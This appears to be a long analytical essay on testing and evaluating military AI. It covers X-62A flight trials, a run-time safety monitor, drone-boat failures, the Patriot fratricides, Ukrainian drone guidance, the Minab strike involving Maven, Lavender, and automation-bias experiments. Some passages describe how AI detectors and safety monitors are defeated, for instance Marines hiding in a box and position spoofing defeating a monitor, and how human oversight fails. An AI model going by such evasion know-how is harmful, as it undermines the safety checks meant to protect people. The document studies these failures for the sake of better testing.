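In April 2026, an AI agent on the X-62A used live infrared data to intercept a real T-38 jet, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026). It completed 27 intercepts in eight flights. Earlier tests had relied heavily on simulated sensor inputs, and these flights were meant to show that live sensor data could guide the AI. A harder trial would let the T-38's pilot try to defeat the sensor, for example by using flares or by flying where the aircraft shows little contrast against the sky.

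In July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced that AI was flying a standard-fleet F-16 modified with a kit that lets the onboard pilot switch between human and AI control. By September, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*, mock dogfights under AI control had become routine and DARPA was turning to combat beyond visual range, where the AI has to infer more from incomplete sensor data. Valpiani, by then a DARPA programme manager, said that "many hard questions remain" about how combat AI will perform in modern war.

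Simulation remains part of these live tests. OECD's *US Air Force Tests AI-Enabled Drone in Live Missile Launch* (2026) describes an uncrewed jet, the YFQ-44A, that located a "digital threat" and launched a real missile under human supervision. The test could show that the aircraft, software and missile worked together, but the threat existed only as data. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* reports more than 100 test points in which agents trained to evade missiles flew the X-62A, and calls the transfer from simulation to flight robust. The missiles in those flights were presumably simulated. If they used the same computer model as in training, good transfer shows that the engineers modelled the aircraft well. Any error in their estimate of how an enemy missile turns would be present in both the simulation and the flight, so neither would expose it.

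Limits on the aircraft's own movement are easier to test. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports flight tests of a run-time monitor on the X-62A. The monitor continually predicts what would happen if the aircraft began a prepared escape manoeuvre, such as a return to level flight. The pilot's commands pass through unchanged as long as the escape would keep the aircraft safely within its limits. As the margin shrinks, the monitor mixes in more of the escape manoeuvre, in a proportion λ that runs from 0, where the pilot has full control, to 1, where the monitor does.

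In 14 scenarios over five flights, the monitor kept the aircraft within its limits on g-force, altitude and area, even when the pilot deliberately tried to exceed them. The pilot was human, but the monitor could supervise an AI in the same way. The method depends on an accurate model of the aircraft and an accurate position. Search notes that an aircraft without satellite navigation may drift by 0.8 nautical miles an hour or more. After an hour of jamming, it could be 1.5 kilometres outside its permitted area while the monitor calculates that it is inside.

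### The failures of 2025

Several US trials in 2025 went wrong with no enemy involved. In May, the Navy tried to launch 30 drone boats that used Lattice, autonomy software from the defence company Anduril. The boats rejected their inputs and idled, and crews spent the night towing them to shore, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* reports that more than a dozen idled. In a follow-up report, four sailors warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone corrected the software configuration immediately. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely.

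In another Navy test, in July, one drone boat stalled and a second crashed into it, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water. Reuters, which obtained videos of the collision, also reported in August 2025 that a drone boat under tow suddenly accelerated a few weeks earlier, capsizing the support boat and throwing its captain into the water. A person with direct knowledge attributed both accidents to software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. The Navy and the boats' makers, Saronic and BlackSea, declined to comment. The Pentagon paused a contract with L3Harris, which supplied some of the autonomy software. L3Harris said it stood behind its product's safety.

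Stopping after a fault can be dangerous when other vessels are nearby. The idle boats in May were a hazard to other vessels, and in July another boat ran into the one that had stalled. Developers often treat stopping as the safe response to a fault, and it may be for a single boat on open water. But a safe response for one machine has to take account of what the machines around it will do, and testers can only check this by running them together.

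An Anduril interceptor drone also crashed in August, starting a 22-acre fire in Oregon. Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* reported that two of the company's Altius drones crashed in Air Force tests in November, one of them after a nosedive of 8,000 feet. Anduril called these "isolated examples" across hundreds of tests and said that Altius had flown more than 2,000 hours. Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* summarises a longer reply, in which the company says that "we do fail … a lot", that it runs thousands of tests a year, and that engineers fixed the fault in the drone boats before testing resumed.

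Anduril has a point, because a developer whose prototypes never fail is probably testing them too gently, and a list of crashes doesn't give a failure rate. But the company's figures don't give one either. Its thousands of tests were spread over many products, so they are weak evidence about Altius, and Reuters could not determine how many Altius flights had failed. Hours flown are also a poor measure for this drone, because the hardest parts of its flight may be the launch and the final dive.

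These incidents are also weaker evidence about learned behaviour than the headlines suggest. Some had mechanical causes, and the known faults in the boats were largely in the connections between systems. Makers have a familiar response to such faults. When a General Atomics drone jet crashed after take-off in April 2026, for example, the company paused all flight tests and opened an investigation, according to Defense One's *General Atomics pauses drone wingman flight tests after crash* (2026). Unlike a broken connection or rotor, an enemy adapts to repairs and looks for new ways to make the system fail.

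### Marines in a cardboard box

The defence analyst Paul Scharre describes a trial that did include a determined opponent. DARPA's Squad X programme had built a detector to sense people approaching an infantry squad. As Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* recounts from Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds*, a squad of Marines spent six days walking around in front of the detector to provide training data. On the seventh day, Phil Root of DARPA offered them a game in which any Marine who touched the robot carrying the detector without being noticed would win.

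The detector missed all eight Marines. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two crept up under a cardboard box, and another held a stripped fir tree in front of him. The training data showed people walking, and the Marines no longer looked like that.

The detector would probably have scored very well if the Marines had spent a seventh day walking. It did badly against the same people in the same place once they had a reason to win and could choose how to approach. Root had set only the goal. If he had listed approaches for them to try, the trial would have covered only the tricks he could think of, which are very unlikely to have included somersaults.

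The story comes from Root's recollection, and Scharre told Task & Purpose that it did not show what AI could do in 2023. A newer detector, trained on far more varied images, may well recognise a person doing a somersault. But retraining on somersaults and boxes would repeat what KataGo's developers did with the ring attack, and testers would need new ideas for the next trial, preferably from new people. The Marines needed no special equipment or knowledge of neural networks, although they had probably learned something from watching the training.

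Large exercises can lack this freedom. *AI on the Frontline* (Kreps, 2025) warns that they may overstate how ready an AI tool is if they leave out the stress and unpredictability of a real adversary. Planners have reason to restrain the opposing team, because if it jams every radio link on the first morning, thousands of troops lose a week of training. A separate trial for the AI system avoids this conflict between training and testing, since the opposing team can win early and then try again.

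### What self-driving cars can teach

Self-driving cars have operated in the real world far more than any autonomous weapon. *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI* (Cummings, 2026) argues that AI weapons will have similar problems, including poor handling of uncertainty, planning failures and latent failure modes, which stay hidden until the right conditions occur. Real-world testing has been essential for finding latent failures in cars, so Cummings warns that testing weapons only in simulation could lead to catastrophic oversights.

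A simulation contains what its builders put into it. They may leave out something they know about, as with the F-16's structural limits, or something they have not thought of, such as a reflection from a wet road that looks like a lane marking. Running more simulations will not show how the system handles what was left out, but a real test, such as a drive on a wet road, might.

The comparison with driverless cars fails because other road users behave differently from an enemy. Drivers and pedestrians can be careless, and a few may tease a driverless car, but they seldom try to make it fail. If an odd road layout confuses cars and they meet it once in a million miles, a fleet that drives ten million miles will meet it about ten times, and engineers can fix the fault. Confusing cars does not make the layout more common, but a trick that confuses a weapon will spread because every enemy unit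 that hears of it will copy it.

Test miles on public roads also put the car in the traffic it will meet in service, whereas a weapon on a test range meets its own side's soldiers, vehicles and jammers. Cummings's argument against relying on simulation therefore applies at least as strongly to weapons, but the remedy works less well for them. Cummings recommends physical test ranges for AI and shared evaluation protocols developed through international collaboration. Ranges would expose many faults in sensors, software and planning, and a shared protocol could set out how to look for them. Armed forces will be much less willing to share the results, because an adversary could use a list of a weapon's latent failures to defeat it.

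### Too few aircraft, ranges and testers

Demand for realistic trials exceeds supply. The Air Force wanted three research projects for the X-62A in the 2027 and 2028 fiscal years and received more than 30 proposals, according to InternetUA's *Американський винищувач із ШІ готують до нових випробувань* (2026). A proposal takes little effort to write, so the count overstates the need, but there is only one X-62A. The converted F-16s will add capacity.

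Testers also lack shared tools. CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025) recommends that the Pentagon give its testers and contractors common, validated simulations, possibly including models of enemy threats, so that each project does not have to build its own. Shared simulations would also make results comparable. But if every system trains and tests against the same mistaken model of an enemy jammer, they could all share a weakness that the tests miss. Keeping a few independent threat models for the final tests would reduce that risk.

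CNAS also suggests adapting test-safety rules to uncrewed systems, because a crash poses different risks to people when nobody is on board. Looser rules could allow more and rougher trials. But people still work close to uncrewed machines during tests, as the capsized support boat showed.

Testing may not help if the right people can't get the data. *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* reports a US Government Accountability Office finding that Air Force officials had difficulty getting timely data on the T-7A, a new training jet, and transferring large files under cybersecurity rules. The T-7A is crewed, but the problem would be worse for a learned system, because testers need to know what data it was trained on before they can choose test conditions that the data didn't cover. CNAS recommends writing this kind of information-sharing into contracts, partly to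 prevent "hidden AI" that testers don't know is there.

Steckler's (2026) Carnegie Endowment study, *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, counts testing among the things that slow the adoption of military AI, but argues for modernising it rather than gutting it. The Pentagon had by then cut its independent test office. Steckler recommends investing in red-teaming and test environments, arguing that how widely troops use AI will depend on how much they trust it. This is a useful reply to the view that testing only causes delay, because delivering a drone a year early achieves nothing if the unit doesn't trust it enough to use it.

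### When the enemy's equipment is a guess

How far a successful trial supports a claim about war depends on how likely the enemy is to create conditions that the testers did not try. Suppose a drone reaches its target in 95 per cent of trials against a copy of the jammer that the enemy is thought to use, and intelligence officers put the chance that the copy is accurate at 70 per cent. If it is wrong, nobody knows how the drone will do. Its overall chance of success is then

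0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × *u*

where *u* is its unknown success rate against the real jammer if the copy is wrong. As *u* can be anything from 0 to 1, the result lies between 66.5 and 96.5 per cent. Another thousand trials against the same copy would make the 95 per cent more precise but would leave almost all of this 30-point range. Capturing a real jammer, or testing the drone against several quite different designs, would do more to narrow it.

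The 70 per cent figure also goes out of date. An enemy that starts losing vehicles to the drone will change its jammers, and may do so faster than the testers can arrange another trial. A trial report should therefore state which threats the testers used, how much freedom the opposing team had, and when the trial took place, so that a commander can judge whether the results still apply to the current enemy.

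Claims about a machine's own limits stay valid longer than claims that depend on the enemy's behavior. If a monitor stops a drone from leaving its permitted area whatever its main software commands, testers can rely on that result without predicting the enemy's tactics, provided that the enemy cannot falsify the drone's position. Evidence of basic failures also stays valid. When a detector misses eight Marines, or a boat stalls in calm water, testers can conclude that this version is not ready without knowing anything about the enemy's equipment.

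## The record from combat

Combat exposes a weapon to a real enemy, allies, civilians and broken radios, but it leaves poorer records than a test range. Some of the most detailed public inquiries into automated engagement concern the Patriot air-defence system, which shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Patriot followed rules that programmers had written and did not learn from data, so systems without machine learning can also behave unexpectedly.

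### Patriot in 2003

Patriot's radar tracks objects in the sky, and its computer sorts them into classes such as aircraft and missiles. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) writes that engineers adapted this mode from Safeguard, a US system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot shares its airspace with many friendly aircraft, none of which fly that high. Hawley, a US Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience with Patriot, calls the system's rules "brittle" because they could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations.

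On 22 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, heading straight for the battery. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, killing both airmen. An RAF board of inquiry found that many failures had combined to cause the accident (Ministry of Defence, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710*, 2004).

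The classification rules had to cover the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, which made them so broad that a jet coming in to land met them. The board thought the rules should have been much tighter and matched to the weapons Iraq was known to have. Tighter rules, however, could miss a missile that nobody knew Iraq had.

A friendly aircraft normally identifies itself by answering a coded radio query, but the Tornado's equipment for this had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The battery had also not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used, which the board thought made the accident more likely. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and knew little about other air traffic. The board lists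 "autonomous" operation as a factor, meaning that the battery was working apart from its headquarters, not that the computer was in charge.

The Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats and gave little attention to false alarms. The board found that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed. FlightGlobal reports that the crew were monitoring up to 50 tracks and that their unit had successfully engaged a real Iraqi missile the day before.

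US Central Command, which ran the war, attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found no negligence by the crew, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British list is more useful than this simpler explanation to anyone assessing such a system, because some transponders will fail in a large air campaign, and the design, procedures and training all have to allow for that.

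After the Tornado incident, units kept their launchers on standby so that commanders could check again before firing. On 2 April, Patriot missiles nevertheless shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Accounts of how this happened differ. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes Central Command's summary, in which two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile. According to the summary, each unit's report made the others more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

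According to Hawley, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer at the command centre ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so making a launcher ready allowed it to fire. The interceptor used its own seeker to search for a missile and found the F/A-18. If Hawley is right, the new safeguard contributed to the second loss, because under it, an ordinary order had an effect the officer did not expect or had forgotten.

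Both accounts also show that agreement between two batteries may be weak evidence that their reports are correct. Interference that reaches both can cause the same error in each, just as one decoy can mislead several identical drones, and the second report then adds no information.

Patriot's failure rate depends on what one counts. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, with eight successes and one probable success. Hawley counts 11 engagements, of which two (18 per cent) were against friendly aircraft. But coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down about one friendly flight in 20,500. By the rule of three, about 61,500 friendly flights would have to pass a Patriot without a loss to rule out a rate that high with 95 per cent confidence.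 That is 1.5 times the number of sorties in the whole campaign.

The Defense Science Board concluded that Patriot's largely automatic mode suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for a sky in which friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to 1. Patriot's designers had chosen that mode for a different kind of war, and the software had changed too little since, if at all. The change in conditions was a distribution shift, even though the system had no training data.

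Hawley had warned the Army about the automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper, after hearing reports of close calls in the 1991 Gulf War. An investigator who read the paper after 2003 told him that he had predicted everything that happened. Because the warning was written before the accidents, it is better evidence than an explanation written afterwards, although nobody knows how many similar warnings about other weapons never came true. Hawley warned of a kind of accident, and a crew could not have used the warning to identify which track would be false. He adds that similar incidents still occurred in later tests, especially when events departed from the script.

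Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that brittleness and similar risks are "upstream design problems, not operator problems". The overbroad rules and the power failure that was not displayed support this claim. The missing codes, the absent radio equipment and the training fit it less well, because even a perfect design review before purchase would not have found a communications set that was still in transit.

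Restricting the system afterwards also carried a risk. The Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, without its specific approval. Hawley points out that missile attacks often leave too little time to get it. Patriot did not fire again in that war and, luckily, no more ballistic missiles came.

### Guided drones in Ukraine

The enemy did not cause Patriot's errors in 2003, but in Ukraine both sides constantly try to make each other's weapons miss. They fly small explosive drones by video link, which often fails on the final approach because of jamming or because the drone drops below the line of sight to the pilot's antenna. Terminal guidance modules, such as the Ukrainian "last mile" module mentioned earlier, take over at that point. The pilot marks a target on the screen, and the software finds the matching patch in each new camera frame and steers the drone to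 keep it in the centre.

Once the software has locked onto a target, radio jamming can no longer divert the drone. *AI and autonomy in contested operations* (Daniels, 2026) describes this as one of the main uses of AI for forces that must expect poor connections or none.

*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), by Kateryna Bondar of CSIS, a Washington think tank, gives the best-known public estimate of the benefit. *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War* (2025), by Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a London defence institute, gives a separate estimate for ordinary drones. In March 2024, Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute gave Congress the clearest figures on the effect of jamming. They are for Excalibur, a US artillery shell that steers by satellite navigation and uses no AI.

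| Weapon | Success rate | Who supplied the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian first-person-view drones | 20–40% reach the target | Watling and Reynolds |
| Drones without autonomous navigation | 10–20% | Bondar |
| Drones with autonomous navigation | 70–80% | Bondar |
| Excalibur shell when first used in Ukraine | 70% | Patt |
| Excalibur shell six weeks later | 6% | Patt |

By Bondar's figures, a unit needs five to ten ordinary drones for each success, but only one or two drones with guidance. The benefit is probably real, because the software removes a common cause of failure, but its size is much less certain. Guidance increases the success rate about fivefold from Bondar's baseline, but only roughly two- to threefold from the RUSI estimate of 20 to 40 per cent. "Reaching the target" may also not mean the same thing as "success", since a drone that reaches a tank often fails to destroy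 it.

Units that receive the modules may have better pilots, and pilots may save guided drones for targets that stand out against the background. Either would make the modules look more effective than they are. An army could measure the effect properly by fitting modules to a random half of a unit's drones and counting every launch, including those in which the pilot never locked on.

A weapon's hit rate can become outdated within weeks. When Excalibur's was 70 per cent, gunners needed between one and two shells per hit on average. Six weeks later they needed about 17 of the same shells, because Russian forces had learned to jam the satellite signals the shells relied on.

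Terminal guidance counters jamming, but opponents have other defences. Smoke can hide the target from the camera, and nets over roads can stop a drone whether a person or a computer is steering it. Both sides also have ways to get past jamming without automation. In 2024 Russian units began to use drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jammers cannot interrupt, and Ukrainian units followed. The cable lets the pilot keep control until impact, but it limits the drone's range and can snag. A fair assessment therefore compares a guidance module with the best alternative for getting past jammers that month, since the best alternative changes over time.

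Decoys are harder to assess. In August 2022 a senior Ukrainian official told the Washington Post that wooden copies of US rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles within a few weeks. People chose those targets after seeing the decoys through drone cameras, so human observers are easy to fool as well. The figure comes from the side that built the decoys, and it does not show whether a guidance module, which follows whatever the pilot marked, makes the problem worse. A module might deny the pilot a last close look, because the radio link has usually gone by the time the drone is near enough to show that the launcher is made of wood.

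### Maven and the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, US missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel, 2026) reported at least 165 civilian deaths. A UN mission later counted 157, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), while Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults had died.

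The school building had once been part of a neighbouring Revolutionary Guard navy base. Just Security reports that between 2013 and 2016, a fence went up between the two, three public entrances opened and a sports field appeared on the asphalt. The US target data did not reflect these changes. People briefed on the military's preliminary findings told The New York Times that the Defense Intelligence Agency's coding still labelled the school a military target when it reached Central Command (*US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*, 2026).

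Bloomberg's investigation of September 2026, summarised in Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026), found that an analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system with no connection to the main intelligence database. Three sources also told CNN that officials, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings to re-check old intelligence. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says these warnings were part of the Pentagon's platform for developing targets.

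The dispute over AI concerns the Maven Smart System, decision-support software made by the US company Palantir. Maven combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence, suggests and ranks targets, and helps staff choose weapons. It uses Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) states that Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a smaller role for Claude, scanning and summarising documents. Neither account establishes what, if anything, Claude did with the file on this school.

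Albergotti's sources, former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, blamed human intelligence work. The base was a fixed site that had probably been on a target list for years, and people had failed to notice the new walls or add public information about the school. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, since even an internet search could have revealed it. This argument assumes that somebody would have asked the software to check, whereas software that ranks database entries can just as easily pass on a wrong one.

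The officials who spoke to Bloomberg six months later cited a combination of outdated intelligence, deep cuts to the staff who work to prevent civilian harm, and overreliance on AI under time pressure. Some Central Command personnel had expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about the site, but it did not. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. The officials were describing an unpublished review, so Erfan's headline is stronger than the evidence supports.

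It isn't clear how Bloomberg's account fits with CNN's. If warnings about old data did appear on the staff's screens, the software worked in that respect and people overrode it. If Maven gave no warning, people may have trusted a check that did not exist. Both accounts could be true if the warnings came from a different part of the targeting process. A force would address overridden warnings by making certain ones impossible to skip, and misplaced trust by telling staff plainly what the software does not check.

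Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. It has since added a function to Maven that rechecks the underlying intelligence for inconsistencies. The Next Web reported in June 2026 that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike. The retired general David Petraeus also said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. Even if a human did make it, that does not establish what that person knew or how much time they had for review.

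A thousand targets in 24 hours is an average of one every 86 seconds, which gives some idea of the pressure. That average is not the time anyone spent on the school, because staff had worked on many of the targets long before and could review several at once. But Bloomberg's sources said that work that once took hours now took minutes, and that the Central Command team responsible for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one. No specialist in civilian harm reviewed the site.

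The Pentagon has not published its findings. Investigators submitted a report to Central Command in April, and an official told CNN that the later delay was because the failures went back years and required further investigation, according to KEYT. In July, Senators Gillibrand, Van Hollen and Kaine (2026) asked for an unclassified version, but Newsweek reported that the Pentagon had released nothing by 26 November. Until the report is published, the outdated record is the best-supported cause, and Maven's contribution remains unresolved.

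The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that Central Command has tightened its procedures and now uses more AI to verify intelligence. This could help, since people find it tedious to compare old and new satellite images of thousands of sites. To check, testers could mix test files on sites that have changed use in with genuine files and count how many the software finds. They would also need to count false alarms, because staff who have seen a hundred needless warnings may dismiss a valid one about a school.

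### Lavender

The Israeli system Lavender assessed people rather than buildings like the one in Minab. *'Lavender'* (2024), Yuval Abraham's investigation for the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, draws on accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza. They said that Lavender scored residents of Gaza on how likely they were to be militants, and that at one stage it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspects. By their account, the army approved its wide use after manually checking several hundred cases and finding that Lavender was right about 90 per cent of the time.

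If that sample was representative, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were marked wrongly. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, and sources said the main check was whether the person was a man. That check would catch women the system had marked by mistake but almost no other errors, so the review would do little to lower the error rate, even though a person had approved every name.

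The Israel Defense Forces rejected this description. They said they do not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. They described the system in question as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people whom soldiers may attack. They said analysts must examine each target independently and confirm that it meets the conditions in international law and the military's own directives.

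This disagreement is partly about words, because a database can hold scores that a learned model produced. The more important question is how analysts used the output. If they examined each case independently, a false score would usually have led only to wasted work, but if they spent 20 seconds on each name, it could have led to a strike on a family home. Records of how long analysts spent on each name and how many they rejected could resolve this, but the public has only anonymous testimony and an official denial.

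Minab is the better-supported example of an error in supporting information that reached the battlefield, since several accounts agree that the target record was wrong. If Abraham's sources are right, Lavender is another example, in which the error began with a learned system. In both cases a person stood between the information and the weapon. Experiments are needed to explain why people accept such advice, but these reports are enough to show that making only recommendations does not make a system low-risk.

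### What combat reports leave out

One well-documented accident can prove that a failure is possible and show how it happened, but calculating a failure rate also requires the number of uses. Patriot is unusual in that outsiders know both the engagements and the sorties. For Minab, Kane and Chaudhry cite Pentagon data for 13,000 strikes in 38 days, but nobody outside the military knows how many of them used Maven's recommendations or how many others hit the wrong place. Journalists examined the Minab strike because it killed more than a hundred children. A missile that destroyed an empty warehouse because of an equally outdated record would probably have attracted no attention.

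Near misses are even more likely to go unrecorded. Suppose that Patriot operators in 2003 caught nine out of ten wrong classifications before firing. Two losses would then imply about 20 wrong classifications, 18 of which left no wreckage and perhaps no report. If operators caught only half, two losses would imply about four wrong classifications. The losses are the same in both cases, but the first system needs better software, while the second needs both better software and better supervision. An armed force can tell the two cases apart only if its crews report the errors they catch before firing.

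Secrecy also leaves gaps in the record, and it hides failures more than successes. The Defense Science Board's full report on Patriot is classified, and Central Command took more than 20 months to release its summary on the F/A-18. Outsiders can recover some facts that the military has not released. Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* (2026) describes how the research group documented the names and ages of the dead in Minab from open sources. Such work can establish who died, but not which recommendation an officer saw on screen. Armies and manufacturers, meanwhile, have an incentive to publish their best hit rates.

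Even a complete record of errors would not show whether the system made matters worse, because people without automation also make fatal mistakes. In a third incident in 2003, US forces mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile system, and a US aircraft fired on it. Albergotti compares military AI to self-driving cars, which can have terrible accidents and still be safer than human drivers overall. The same may be true of some targeting software, but showing this would require the human error rate on the same targets, which he does not give. He also notes that automation increases the number of strikes. If software halves the error rate but the force strikes three times as many targets, the number of wrong strikes rises by half.

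The evidence from Minab includes no comparison with a staff that worked from the same database without Maven. Such a staff might also have hit the school, since the record was wrong before any software ranked it. But with fewer targets a day, it might have had time to compare an old photograph with a new one. An armed force could test this without waiting for another war by giving old target files, some with known errors, to staffs with and without the software and counting the errors each group finds.

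## Experiments on human operators who supervise AI

Combat records seldom show how many of a machine's mistakes people caught. Experimenters can measure this because they decide beforehand which recommendations will be wrong. Their results help test the common claim that AI in a support role is safer than an autonomous weapon because a person makes the decision.

### Approving, stopping and setting limits

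The three main ways people supervise military AI differ most in what happens if the person does nothing, whether from distraction, doubt or a broken radio link.

| Form of supervision | When the person decides | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | Before every action | The system waits |
| Supervising with the power to stop | While the system is acting | The action goes ahead |
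| Setting limits in advance | Before the system starts | The system acts within its limits |

A human who must approve an action is usually called "in the loop", and one who can stop it is "on the loop". Patriot's manual and automatic modes are examples. If the human is slow, a system that needs approval may let a real missile through, and one that acts unless stopped may shoot down a friendly jet. A commander who sends a drone beyond radio range has to rely on limits set in advance, such as a permitted area and a time by which the drone must give up. Limits don't require quick reactions, but they only help in situations the commander foresaw.

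*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of error that automation bias causes: errors of commission, in which people follow bad advice, and errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. Most experiments, including the paper's own, give people advice and count errors of commission. They are therefore better evidence about operators who approve an AI's actions than about operators who supervise it with the power to stop it, whose typical error is failing to intervene.

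### Identifying aircraft with an adviser

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested about 1,000 adults from each of nine countries in North America, Europe, Asia and Oceania. Each sample represented the country's adults, except in China and Russia, where the samples covered only city dwellers.

Participants had to use the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. They first did five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit. In the next ten rounds, they had 10 or 7 seconds and could see only part of the aircraft. In the harder rounds, one of the three identifying features was completely hidden.

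After each answer, a "team member" offered its own identification, and the participant could keep the first answer or switch. The researchers randomly varied whether the team member was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether it was right. This gave eight conditions, and in a ninth, participants received no advice.

Participants switched in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the chance of switching depended on a person's background in AI, a score that combined knowledge, familiarity and experience. It was 20 per cent for people with the least background, peaked at 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this pattern to people who know a little about AI overestimating how well they understand it.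 If so, a one-day introductory course could make operators more reliant on AI. But the fall at the top of the scale is based on few people, since only 25 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly.

People who got every practice round wrong switched in response to AI advice more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those with a perfect score. A description of extensive testing increased switching overall but made little difference to people with low general trust in AI.

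Switching was not necessarily a mistake, because the adviser was right about half the time. The average participant got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than chance, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The experiment is therefore better evidence of when people rely on AI than of how often they rely on it wrongly.

### The same task at West Point

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets identified the aircraft correctly in 77 per cent of practice rounds, compared with 52 per cent for the survey group.

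In the easier rounds, where a careful person could check the AI's advice against the picture, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 per cent of the time and civilians 9.0 per cent. These rates appear to include rounds in which the AI was right. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for skill, age, sex and attitudes to AI, the rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians.

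They also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 44 to 45 per cent of rounds, but this rate is probably too high. The cadets played 1,180 easier rounds, and 44 per cent of these, about 519, would have had AI advice. The published total is 516, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer, so there was nothing to change.

Rejecting correct advice can be as deadly as accepting wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output.

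Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI made the cadets more careful. That is plausible, but the cadets' measured background in AI did not predict who followed wrong advice. Timing may also explain some of the difference, because the civilians took the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. The cadets were answering a 12-minute survey for a little course credit, and officers in the middle of a war may behave differently.

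Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust, but the "tested" adviser was no more accurate than the untested one, so the description increased cadets' trust without improving the advice they received. Real test results should be a better guide to accuracy. But if an enemy learns to deceive a system after it has passed its tests, operators may check it less because it is certified, even though the deception makes checking more necessary.

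### When the cue comes first

Participants in the aircraft experiments committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, which helps people resist bad advice. Software that recommends targets usually gives its answer first, showing an officer a name or a place that it has already labelled.

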